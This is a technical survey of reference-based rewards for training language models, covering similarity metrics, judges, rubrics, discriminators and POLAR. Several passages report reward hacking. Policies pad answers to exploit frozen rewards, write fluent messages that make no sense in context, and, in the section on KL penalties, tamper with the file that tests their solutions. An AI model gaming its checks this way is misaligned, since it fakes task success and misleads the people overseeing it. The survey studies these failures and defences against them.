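The reward thus depends on the reasoning and never on an answer of the policy's own. Its justification is short. Suppose only one string of text counts as correct. After reasoning $z$, the policy would write that string with probability $\pi(y^* \mid x, z)$, so this is also the average reward it would get from an exact-match checker:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,z)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

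If a line of reasoning leads to the reference answer, "Canberra", 80% of the time, a checker that grades one sampled answer returns 1 or 0, while VeriFree returns 0.8 every time. The two rewards have the same average, but VeriFree's updates are less noisy.

VeriFree also uses the same probability to weight a second part of each update, which trains the policy to write the reference answer after its reasoning. Two earlier methods gave this part full weight whatever the probability. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a policy that reasons its way to 7 apples when the answer is 6. Full weight would train the policy to write "6" after an argument for 7, whereas VeriFree gives this training very little weight.

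On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a separate verifier model, which takes more compute, reached 47.0%.

Reasoning earns the highest reward when it leaves the policy certain to write the reference word for word. Reasoning that leads to the right answer in other words earns less. Suppose the reference for the "strawberry" question is "3", and after a sound count the policy writes "3" 40% of the time and "three" 60% of the time. Its answer is always right, but its reward is 0.4. The policy can learn the preferred spelling of a short answer, but a paragraph has too many good phrasings for any one of them to be likely.

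*RLPR* changes the formula to handle longer references. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replace the probability of the whole reference, which is a product over its tokens, with the average probability per token:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i}\pi(y^*_i \mid x, z, y^*_{<i}), \qquad \hat r = \text{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1)$$

The correction $r'$ is the same average without any reasoning, so $\hat r$ measures how much the reasoning helped. Averaging makes the reward less sensitive to one unexpected word. If the three tokens of a reference have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues trained with the product instead, the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5. VeriFree avoids the problem by leaving out prompts whose references are longer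 than seven tokens.

The average has its own weakness, which is that wrong reasoning can still earn a high reward. In the Canberra example, with each word treated as one token, a policy that has reasoned its way to Sydney may still give the first five words of the reference a probability near 1, and "Canberra" only 0.01. The average is then 0.84, almost the same as the Sydney sentence's unigram precision of 5/6. Correct reasoning that raises "Canberra" to 0.99 gets nearly 1. With the product, the reward for the correct reasoning would be 99 times the reward for the wrong reasoning. Subtracting $r'$ removes much of this problem, because the five easy words are just as easy without reasoning. If the policy would have given "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 without reasoning, the corrected rewards are 0 for the wrong reasoning and 0.08 for the correct reasoning. Even with this correction, the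 decisive word counts for less as the reference gets longer.

To test the reward, Yu and colleagues had people mark eight answers to each of 50 general questions as right or wrong. They computed the ROC-AUC, the chance that the reward ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. According to Gupta and Joshi, RLPR's reward reached about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model trained as a verifier. The comparison puts checkers that return only 0 or 1 at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they produce many ties. A checker that accepted no wrong answers and 22% of the right ones would get 0.61. Still, a checker that misses most right answers is a poor reward, and the probabilities clearly contain information that it lacks. On mathematics, the rule-based checker already reached 0.95.

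Training results show the same pattern, but with smaller margins. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 when trained with RLPR, 52.6 with rule-based rewards, 52.0 with the trained verifier and 49.4 in Yu and colleagues' rerun of VeriFree.

Neither formula gives full credit to paraphrases. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that rewards like RLPR's therefore make a policy overfit to the wording of the reference. They add a bonus for departing from it. With $r(y)$ as the average token probability of the policy's own answer $y$, and $r(y^*)$ as that of the reference, the reward is

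$$\bar r = \alpha\, r(y^*) + \beta\,\Delta r\;\mathbb{1}\Big\{\Delta r \le \frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\Big\}, \qquad \Delta r = \max\big(r(y^*) - r(y),\, 0\big)$$

The policy earns the bonus when its answer is somewhat less probable than the reference, and the permitted gap grows with its confidence in the reference. The idea is that a policy whose reasoning makes the reference likely has probably solved the problem, so a less probable answer is probably a rephrasing of the reference. The formula does not check that the two answers agree.

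The bonus raised the average of Qwen2.5-7B on six reasoning benchmarks from 50.0 to 51.3, but nearly all of the gain came from AIME 2024, a contest with just 30 questions. Llama's average barely changed. Gains on seven tests of logic, coding and writing were larger, averaging 9.5 points. The trained policy also gave more probability to paraphrases of the reference than a policy trained with RLPR did. That supports the diagnosis, though the 3.35-point gain on writing, where the problem should be worst, is among the smaller ones.

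### A judge with the reference in view

A language model can also read the prompt, the candidates and the reference, and decide which candidate is better. Its instructions determine what counts as similar, so researchers can compare similarity with quality directly.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open-weight judges on five datasets of human preferences, using reference answers written by GPT-4o. One prompt asked which answer followed the instruction better, with the reference as an aid. Another asked only which answer was more similar to the reference. A third gave no reference.

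| Dataset | No reference | Which is more similar? | Which is better, given the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 83.4% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 67.8% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| MTBench | 70.9% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum | 71.0% | 72.9% | 74.5% |
| HREF | 75.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% |
| Average | 73.7% | 77.7% | 79.1% |

This is the cleanest available comparison of similarity with quality, because the judges, answers and references stay the same. Asking about quality worked better than asking about similarity on every dataset, but by only 1.4 points on average. Asking only about similarity to a reference gained 4.0 points over using no reference. So when the reference is good, most of the benefit comes from having it rather than from the exact question.

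The gap between the two questions may be larger than the table shows. The prompt about quality also tells the judge to consider how closely each answer matches the reference, and quality may still influence a judge that is looking for similarity. All the references came from a strong model, so the experiment can't show what happens when the reference is bad.

The instructions need to be explicit. Two older prompts that supplied the reference with little guidance averaged 74.0% and 74.8%. References also helped weak judges more than strong ones. They raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 72.3% to 77.5%, but Llama-3.1-70B's by only 0.3 points.

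This kind of judge has no fixed formula, so an answer can in principle score higher than the reference. But the quality prompt discourages content that isn't in the reference, so an answer with a useful addition may score lower than one without it.

The same team then tried the judges in training. They first trained two models to reproduce answers by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote five answers per prompt, and the team used several scoring methods to pick the best and worst. They then trained each model on those pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (Rafailov and colleagues), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In the two judge rows below, the model itself is the judge.

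| Scoring method | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE (shared words) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without the reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
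| ArmoRM, a reward model without references | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The POLAR experiments lack this kind of comparison, but POLAR isn't one of the methods tested here. Adding the reference improves the judge in all four columns, by 2.3 to 5.6 points, although the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Both measures of surface similarity do worse than a judge that never sees the reference.

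Rewarding shared words worked much less well here than in BLEUBERI, where BLEU nearly matched a reward model. One likely reason is that these models had already learned to imitate the references, so they had less to gain from a reward for similarity. The judged benchmarks don't show how the methods compare on reasoning or factual accuracy.

A judge can score one answer at a time as well. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the simplest version asks a language model to compare an answer $y$ with the reference and rate it from 1 to 10, then rescales the rating to lie between 0 and 1. Their main method puts a step in between. A strong model reads the reference and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and the judge grades the answer against those. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

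$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with weights $w_j$ of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Suppose the rubric for the Canberra question has an essential criterion, naming Canberra, and an optional one, adding that Sydney is larger but not the capital. "Canberra" and the full reference sentence both score 1.0/1.3, or 0.77. An answer that adds the remark about Sydney scores 1, and so beats the reference. A good answer loses marks only for merits that the rubric's author didn't think to list.

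In a variant that did better overall, the judge sees the whole rubric but gives a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against rubrics by physicians:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a reference | 23.9% |
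| Rating against the reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric, written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric, written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric, written from the reference | 35.9% |

Giving the judge the reference answer directly raises the HealthBench score by 7.8 points, and using the reference to write the rubric raises it by 3.9. Training with a rubric based on the reference scores 4.2 points higher than training with a direct rating against it. However, HealthBench favors rubric-based training because it also grades answers with rubrics. On a multiple-choice science test, rubrics had only a small advantage over the direct rating. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini was also the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that learned its quirks would have scored higher in both.

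How much a reference helps also depends on the task. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges with and without a reference on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. The reference improved the overall accuracy of all five, by 2.8 points for Kimi-K2.5 at the low end and 8.3 for Qwen3-14B at the high end. Averaged over the judges, the gain was 9.4 points on predicting sentences and other decisions, 7.8 on extracting information from documents and 7.1 on legal knowledge, but only 0.6 on drafting documents such as indictments. On these drafting tasks, the reference lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o by 3.2 points and of Kimi-K2.5 by 5.2.

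The writing category has 124 pairs, so the two losses amount to only a handful of judgments. The large gains elsewhere are also less convincing than they look, because annotators used the reference answers to write the rubrics behind the preference labels, so a judge with the reference could see part of the marking scheme. But this should have helped with writing too, and it mostly didn't. A reference settles what a criminal sentence should be, whereas a good indictment can differ from the reference in many ways, and some judges apparently mistake those differences for faults.

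### POLAR among the alternatives

POLAR is most like a judge that is given the reference answer. Both take a complete answer as the reference and can weigh several qualities at once. But POLAR returns a number directly and doesn't follow written instructions, so a developer can't tell it to ignore length or prioritize accuracy. It also has by far the largest upfront cost of any method here, because of its pretraining.

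| Method | What it compares | What developers must train | What the reference must contain | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | Words and word sequences | Nothing | Typical wording, at about the right length | A near-copy with a false fact beats a correct answer in other words |
| Embeddings, BERTScore | Vectors for whole texts or tokens | Nothing, given an existing embedding model | The content that a good answer should cover | Texts on the same topic can look alike even if they disagree |
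| Rule-based verifier | Final answers | Nothing | One definite answer that the rule can read | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms |
| Model-based verifier | Final answers | Nothing, or a specialised verifier | One definite answer | Accepts some wrong or empty answers |
| VeriFree, RLPR | The policy's reasoning with the reference, by how likely it makes the reference | Nothing beyond the policy | An answer in words the policy might use; at most seven tokens for VeriFree | Gives too little credit to paraphrases |
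| Judge with the reference | Whole answers, under written instructions | Nothing, given a capable language model | A good complete answer | Can mark down good departures from the reference, especially in writing |
| Rubric from the reference | The answer with a list of criteria | Nothing, given capable language models | The points that an expert would insist on | Misses merits that are not on the list |
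| POLAR | Whole answers, by a learned mixture of likely source and quality | A reward model, on up to 3.6 trillion tokens and 150,000 human rankings | A good complete answer in the desired form | Can score a correct answer in another form well below one that matches |

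## Discriminators trained against the policy, and what optimisation does to similarity

POLAR's weights stay fixed while a policy trains against it. The reference answer supplied with each prompt determines which policy POLAR rewards, so a developer can change the target by changing the references. An older family of methods builds the target into the discriminator by training it to recognise one source, such as a human expert or a stronger model, and keeps retraining it on the policy's latest answers. Most of these discriminators score an answer without a reference.

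The difference matters most when training pushes hard on the reward.

### A discriminator that keeps up with the policy

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. It builds on generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. GAIL starts from records of an expert's behaviour. It alternates between training a discriminator to separate the expert's behaviour from the policy's and updating the policy with the discriminator's output as the reward, so nobody has to write down what the expert was trying to achieve. Dou and colleagues cite GAIL as earlier work on discriminators as rewards, and point out that such methods mostly imitate a single expert on a single task.

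Retraining changes what the reward measures. By the density-ratio result from the section on pretraining, an ideal discriminator scores an answer by how much likelier it is under the target than under the source of the negatives. In GAIL the negatives come from the policy itself, so the score changes as the policy does. Take the earlier toy case, where the target A answers short 90% of the time and the policy starts out as B, which answers short 30% of the time:

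| Policy's share of short answers | Lead of short answers, discriminator retrained | Lead of short answers, discriminator frozen at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| 60% | 1.79 | 3.04 |
| 90% (same as A) | 0 | 3.04 |
| 99% | −2.40 | 3.04 |

The retrained discriminator stops favouring short answers once the policy matches A, and favours long ones if the policy overshoots. The frozen one keeps favouring short answers, so only the KL penalty can keep the policy from overshooting. With $\beta = 1$ the penalty happens to stop it exactly at A, but a weaker penalty lets it overshoot.

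The middle column assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every update. In practice, it lags behind the policy and makes mistakes, and much of the research since GAIL has tried to keep the two models in balance.

### Imitating GPT-5-Chat

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, applied this approach to chatbots. Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the output of another, called the teacher. The teacher here was GPT-5-Chat, which gives outsiders its text but not its probabilities. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), sets the policy $G$ against a discriminator $D$:

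$$\max_{G}\,\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_t)}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_t)-D(x,G(x))\big)\big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the teacher's answer to prompt $x$, and $G(x)$ is the policy's. The expression is the Bradley-Terry loss with the teacher's answer as the preferred answer. The discriminator lowers this loss by scoring the teacher's answers above the policy's, and the policy raises it by writing answers that score higher.

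Chi and colleagues collected one GPT-5-Chat answer to each of 200,000 prompts from real conversations. They first trained the policy to reproduce these answers for one pass, and trained the discriminator on the same data. They then ran the adversarial game for two passes. At each step the policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and the update made answers more likely if they scored above the average for the eight. The warm-up mattered because a discriminator that can easily tell the policy's answers from GPT-5-Chat's gives the policy little to learn from. The relative size of the two models also mattered. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with one of 7 billion lowered a 3-billion-parameter policy's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

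GPT-4o answered each test prompt itself, then rated its own answer and the model's out of ten. The scores below are the model's percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 is a tie. The columns are four sets of test prompts, of which only LMSYS comes from the same source as the training prompts.

| Qwen2.5-14B | LMSYS | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna | Average tokens per answer, LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
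| Before training | 50.0 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 322 |
| Supervised on the teacher's answers | 50.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 319 |
| GAD | 52.1 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 439 |
| GPT-5-Chat (the teacher) | 51.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 329 |

The policy ends slightly above its teacher on all four sets, but the scale compresses differences. If GPT-4o gave its own answers 8 out of 10, the policy's score of 52.1 would correspond to a rating of 8.70 and the teacher's 51.7 to 8.56, while the untrained policy would get 8.0. The untrained policy was therefore already close to the teacher. Chi and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length, which favours GAD because the teacher's score involved no such selection.

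People compared the GAD-trained policies with the same models before training and after supervised training. They preferred GAD's answers more than half the time, and in nearly every comparison they preferred the alternative less than 30% of the time. They did not compare GAD with GPT-5-Chat.

Supervised training produced a policy that shared more word sequences with the teacher than GAD's policy did, but it scored lower. At least in this range, resembling the teacher's wording is evidently different from resembling the teacher in ways that a judge values.

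Ma and colleagues later trained their own GAD policies and used three other models as judges. On the LMSYS prompts, their Qwen2.5-7B policy scored 49.1, 39.6 and 44.6 under the three judges, where Chi and colleagues had reported 50.8. GAD still beat supervised training on average under every judge, but whether a policy reaches parity with a reference depends heavily on which model judges it.

### Old answers, paired answers and chosen features

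A discriminator that takes its negative examples only from the policy's latest answers can lose the ability to detect older mistakes. Suppose a policy used to invent facts and now refuses too many questions. The new negatives are mostly refusals, so the discriminator is barely trained to penalise invented facts, and the policy may start inventing them again.

Ma and colleagues therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with stored comparisons from earlier steps, which they call persistent negatives. The policy's updates still use only fresh answers. Adding persistent negatives raised average scores over GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the policy and the judge, and scores improved in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and test set. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once, compared with six times for GAD.

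Stored answers also shift the target. Suppose the policy in the toy case has reached A's 90% short answers, but the stored answers date from when only 60% were short. The negatives are then 75% short, so short answers still score $\ln 3$, about 1.10, higher than long ones, and the reward pushes the policy past A. Ma and colleagues allow for such a bias in their analysis and show that the method still helps if it reduces random error by more than the bias adds. Their store covers only about the last 16 updates, so its contents are rarely that out of date.

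*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives the discriminator a reference answer again. In its method, RARO, a critic reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, writes out its reasoning, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives the full reward if the critic picks the policy's answer and partial reward for a tie. A single language model is trained as both policy and critic.

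The tie option solves a problem that arises in GAIL when the policy's answers become as good as the expert's. A critic without that option can then only pick at random, and the policy's reward becomes noise. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the option lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%. Judging answers singly lowered it to 36.9%. The largest drop, to 35.4%, came from discarding old answers, which fits Ma and colleagues' diagnosis.

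RARO's critic is the closest of these discriminators to POLAR because it compares two answers to the same prompt. But it learns to recognise only one kind of expert, and it gets better at this as training goes on.

In GAD and RARO, as in POLAR, the discriminator learns its own basis for comparing answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) instead lets a practitioner choose it. Its method, PARED, reduces each answer to a few named features, and a simple statistical model uses only those to separate expert answers from the policy's. The experiments used eight features: helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from another language model, the shares of five topics, and length. The fitted coefficients show which features the reward favours.

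Training Qwen2.5-3B to reproduce 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, some written for adults and some for children, produced a model that beat the original in 79.0% of comparisons that weren't ties, according to an AI judge. Further training with PARED raised this to 85.8%. Directly optimising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings instead lowered it to 73.8%, so it was better to learn the levels of these qualities in GPT-5.1's answers than to maximise both.

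### Is it safe to push harder on similarity?

A reward for similarity seems to have a natural limit, because a copy of the reference gets the highest score. Even under strong optimisation, the worst outcome would be a policy that reproduces good answers. An absolute score has no such limit, because some strange, unanticipated text might always score higher than the best real answer.

The premises are true for a single answer and an exact measure of similarity. BLEU never exceeds 1, and a copy of the reference scores 1. But the premises describe only the end point of optimisation. A policy that can't produce the reference will learn to give the highest-scoring answer it can produce, and under BLEU that could be the sentence that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia.

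The conclusion also fails for a policy that has to answer without seeing the reference, as every policy does. In the toy version of POLAR's pretraining, with references drawn from A, short answers outscored long ones by 0.72 on average. Given that lead and a policy that starts at B, the exact solution of the penalised objective answers short 47% of the time with $\beta = 1$, matches A's 90% with $\beta$ at about 0.24, and answers short 99.8% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. So even though the scores in this example contain no errors, lowering $\beta$ moves the policy past the target and towards always giving the most typical answer.

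Learned scores contain errors that a policy can exploit during optimisation. To test this, Chi and colleagues gave the policy one pass of supervised training, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, and then used that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the policy was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. In GAD, where the discriminator is retrained, the policy showed no such collapse throughout training, though its answers didn't stay at the teacher's length either, as the table above shows.

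Wiliński and colleagues could see from the coefficients of their own frozen reward why it failed. It gave credit for length, because the expert answers had been longer than the policy's when they fitted it. The policy's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the expert answers averaged 532. By the end, the reward rated a random policy answer as more expert-like than a random expert answer about 92% of the time. The policy's win rate against the original model fell from 79.0% before this stage of training to 58.1%.

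Refitting the discriminator during training kept answers near 648 tokens. Freezing it did harm only because its features included length, which the policy could increase almost without limit. With length removed, the frozen reward reached a win rate of 83.7%, and the refitted one reached 84.6%.

A defender of POLAR could reasonably reply that neither of those frozen discriminators was given a reference answer when scoring. A reward model that compares an answer with a 330-token reference should detect that a 1,300-token answer is very different.

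In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot for emotional support, using WorldPM-72B, further trained on their own preference data, as the reward model. When it scored each answer on its own, the policy began to exploit it after about 3,000 samples by writing ever longer replies. When the reward was the probability that the answer would be preferred to a reference, the same exploitation began after about 4,000 samples.

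This is weak evidence against similarity rewards, because that reward measures superiority to the reference and not closeness to it. An answer can always score further above the reference, so the reference never set a limit on the policy. And if the team computed the probability in the usual way, from the difference between two separate scores, the reference could not change the order of the candidates. A longer answer that scored higher alone would also have scored higher against the reference. The delay might come from the logistic function, which flattens large differences. The experiment does show that including a reference in the formula is not enough, and that the reward model has to penalise departures from it.

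*Echo-N1* also suggests that a discriminator's accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to how well it holds up under optimisation. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge to tell human messages from machine-written ones, which makes it a frozen discriminator with people as the target. One version, which read each message without the conversation around it, was right about 91% of the time, even on examples picked to be difficult. Training against it still led to severe reward hacking, with the policy writing natural-sounding messages that made no sense in context. A version that read the conversation was right on only 31% of the difficult examples, but it was the only one the team could use for training.

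No direct test of POLAR seems to be available. Its model card, *POLAR-7B*, lists "significantly reducing reward hacking" among its features but reports no experiment. In the card's examples, a copy of the reference always scores highest, but it competes with at most six other candidates, and reinforcement learning tries many more. Neither training loss requires a copy to have the highest possible score, and the final layer can output any number.

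The published scores give mixed evidence on length bias, the failure seen most often elsewhere. In the "strawberry" examples, the preferred length follows the reference. When the reference spells out the word, as on the model card, a correct answer that also spells it out scores 4.7 points higher than a correct short one. With the short reference in the POLAR paper, the short answer scores higher, so padding would lower the score only in that case. In the *Dune* example, though, an answer that was far too long still outscored one that was short and accurate but not witty.

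After training with POLAR, every policy's average scores rose in all six benchmark categories, which would be unlikely if the policies had been exploiting the reward badly. However, this result covers only one level of optimisation pressure. A proper test would train the same policy with progressively weaker penalties, or for progressively longer, and plot people's judgments of its answers alongside the POLAR score. If similarity had a natural limit, the two curves would level off together. The main experiments in the POLAR paper compare policies before and after training and don't include such a plot.

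The KL penalty itself may be a poor safeguard. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave policies arithmetic puzzles and let them rewrite the file that tested their solutions. Policies rewarded only for passing the test learned to tamper with it. The two KL penalties they tried left the share of cheating above 96%. Multiplying the test result by the score of a retrained discriminator cut it to 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. Cheating spread briefly around step 30. It probably then became common enough to distinguish the policy's answers from the demonstrations, so the discriminator learned to penalise it. A frozen reward model like POLAR can't adapt in this way.

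### Can a policy surpass its reference?

Whether a policy can surpass its reference depends on the standard of comparison. If the standard is closeness to one reference answer, no answer can score higher than the reference itself. An exact measure of similarity should penalise even an improvement, such as a funnier joke about *Dune* than the one in the reference.

If the goal is to match the target policy's whole distribution of answers, the best possible result is that no discriminator can tell the trained policy from the target. PARED's frozen reward identified the policy as the expert 92% of the time, which appears better than a tie but does not indicate a closer match.

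GPT-4o rated the GAD policy's answers slightly higher than those of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat (52.1 against 51.7). These scores measure GPT-4o's preference rather than similarity to the teacher, so a policy can outscore its own reference. The policy's answers were also a third longer than the teacher's, and a bias towards detail in GPT-4o's ratings could account for the whole difference.

Imitation can produce a real improvement. Suppose a teacher answers a certain type of question correctly 60% of the time, and its mistakes are scattered over many different wrong answers. The references contain those mistakes, but the method that leads to the right answer still agrees with more references than any one faulty method does. A policy that learns this method across many prompts could therefore be right nearly every time. It would be better than its teacher but also less like it, because it would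 have dropped the teacher's mistakes. This is the same drift towards the typical answer that the toy case showed with short answers. It helps only if mistakes are scattered, because a mistake the teacher makes every time is itself the typical answer.

GAD's experiments can't show whether this happened, since nobody measured accuracy separately. In a second experiment, Chi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher for Llama-3.1-8B. The policy scored higher than its teacher on two test sets and lower on the other two, by at most 1.1 points.

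Human writers have been harder to beat. In comparisons judged by GPT-5, poems from RARO's largest policy beat the experts' poems 25% of the time. A policy that Damani and colleagues trained to write stories won 22% of its comparisons with human stories. Both policies started below 3%, so imitation improved them a lot, but they still didn't match the human writers.

### Manner without ability

A policy that is less capable than its reference may learn only the reference's style. An expert's answers are fluent, organised and confident as well as correct. If the policy can reproduce the style but not the correctness, a reward for similarity will make it sound like an expert while it keeps making mistakes. It may end up worse than before, because readers are more likely to doubt a wrong answer when it sounds hesitant.

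Reinforcement learning is likely to teach a policy common traits before rare ones, because an update can strengthen only what the policy already does sometimes. Suppose a policy writes in a confident tone in one answer out of three and solves a hard problem in one out of a thousand. A group of eight answers will include at least one confident answer 96% of the time and at least one correct answer 0.8% of the time. Even if the discriminator rewarded both equally, the policy would learn the tone long before it learned to solve the problem.

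Damani and colleagues observed this pattern in a bug-fixing experiment. The demonstrations were fixes written by people, which usually change very little. A policy trained only to fool the discriminator learned to make similarly small edits, but its fixes were no more likely to work. Adding a reward for passing the tests raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. The team points out that if correctness had been easy to learn from the demonstrations, the discriminator alone would have served as a test.

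The results of RARO are strong evidence on the other side. Its policies also learned from demonstrations alone, and they got much better at solving problems:

| Task and size of model | Before training | Supervised on expert answers | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
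| Mathematics problems, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Cai and colleagues report that on the number puzzle the policy began to propose combinations, check them and backtrack, while the policy trained by supervision did not. The policy can't have learned this by imitating the expert answers, because the critic was given only the final answers and never compared the reasoning behind them.

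The two discriminators differ in which errors they can detect. The bug-fixing discriminator read the problem, the faulty program and one proposed fix, then gave a score without reasoning first. To tell a working fix from a broken one, it would have had to predict what the program would do without running it. RARO's critic saw the expert's answer alongside the policy's and could reason before deciding, which made wrong answers much easier to detect. Without the written reasoning, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as after supervised training. The tasks also differ, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

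It suggests that imitation can teach an ability if the discriminator can detect its absence and the policy sometimes succeeds. POLAR partly meets the first condition. It compares responses with a reference, and it gave low scores to wrong counts of the r's in "strawberry", but it can't reason before scoring. A wrong step deep in a long proof would presumably be harder for it to detect than a wrong count.

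The benchmark results fit this. Training with POLAR-7B raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on AlpacaEval far more than its mathematics scores. Much of what the model learned, though not all, may have been style. A policy trained with BLEU made more accurate claims, which suggests that a policy can learn some substance from even a crude measure of similarity, provided that the references contain it.

### What happens to variety

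As the toy case showed, a similarity reward with one reference per prompt encourages a policy to always give the typical answer, which also removes its variety.

Using several references per prompt, as Dou and colleagues suggest, would not necessarily help. Averaging the reward over the references makes it less noisy, but short answers in the toy case still match nine references in ten. Scoring each answer against its closest reference would help more. With 20 references from A, a long answer would match at least one of them 88% of the time, so the policy would lose little reward by giving long answers, but every prompt would need 20 references.

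A retrained discriminator can also protect variety by learning that the policy does something too often. Damani and colleagues trained policies to write stories and had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each for tone, genre, pacing and other features. When the only reward was a language model's preference for the policy's story over a human one, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, while almost no human stories were. Adding the discriminator kept the mix of features much closer to the human one but slightly lowered the win rate.

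An ideal discriminator scores a story by the log of the density ratio between human and policy stories. If half of the policy's stories are ominous and a tenth of the human ones are, an ominous story scores $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points, below one that isn't. The gap disappears when the shares become equal. One human story per prompt is enough, because the discriminator learns the proportions from the whole collection.

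POLAR would probably err in the other direction. It compares each story with its own reference and doesn't consider what the policy wrote for other prompts. Nine in ten references would not be ominous, so unless the prompt indicated the tone, an ominous story would usually differ from its reference, and the policy would learn to stop writing ominous stories.

Retraining doesn't guarantee variety either. Chi and colleagues set up a miniature version of GAD in which the teacher's answers fell into several clusters and the policy could cover only one well. Supervised training spread the policy thinly over all of them, while adversarial training concentrated it on the clusters it could reach. They consider this an advantage because a small model that attempts everything its teacher does will do much of it badly.

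The story experiment measured variety across prompts, not how much a policy's answers to the same prompt vary after training with POLAR. A developer could measure that with little compute by sampling the same prompt a hundred times before and after training.

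## Who sets the preferences when a reference defines the reward

According to Dou and colleagues, a developer can choose any policy as the target, so their training objective "eliminates reliance on manually defined preferences". But a reward has to favour some answers over others. If the objective doesn't determine which ones, something else must, and the reference is the obvious candidate. The argument goes like this:

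1. Pretraining favours no criterion.
2. The reward rises with closeness to the reference.
3. So what earns a high reward on a prompt depends on the reference.
4. So whoever picks the references sets the preferences.

In POLAR's reinforcement learning experiments, each reference was an answer drawn at random from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, and no human annotators took part. If the references set the preferences, then the preferences in those experiments came from four models made by two companies. Elsewhere in the paper, the team criticises language models used as judges because their rewards reflect "the biases and preferences of the models used". The same criticism could apply to references written by language models.

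### How far the argument holds

Pretraining is neutral only in that the reward model doesn't score short answers above long ones until it has a reference. The make-up of the model pool still determines how much weight length gets relative to accuracy.

The score only roughly tracks closeness to the reference. An exact copy of the reference scores highest in all of the developers' published examples, but in the *Dune* example a completely different joke outscored a near-copy with false details. Because the model was also trained on human rankings, its score partly reflects quality. Nobody seems to have published a test with a bad reference.

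The "strawberry" scores are direct evidence that the reward depends on the reference, since the higher-scoring form matched the reference's. But with either reference, a correct total scored higher than a wrong one in the same form. So the reference determines only part of what POLAR rewards, and on questions with a right answer that may be the smaller part.

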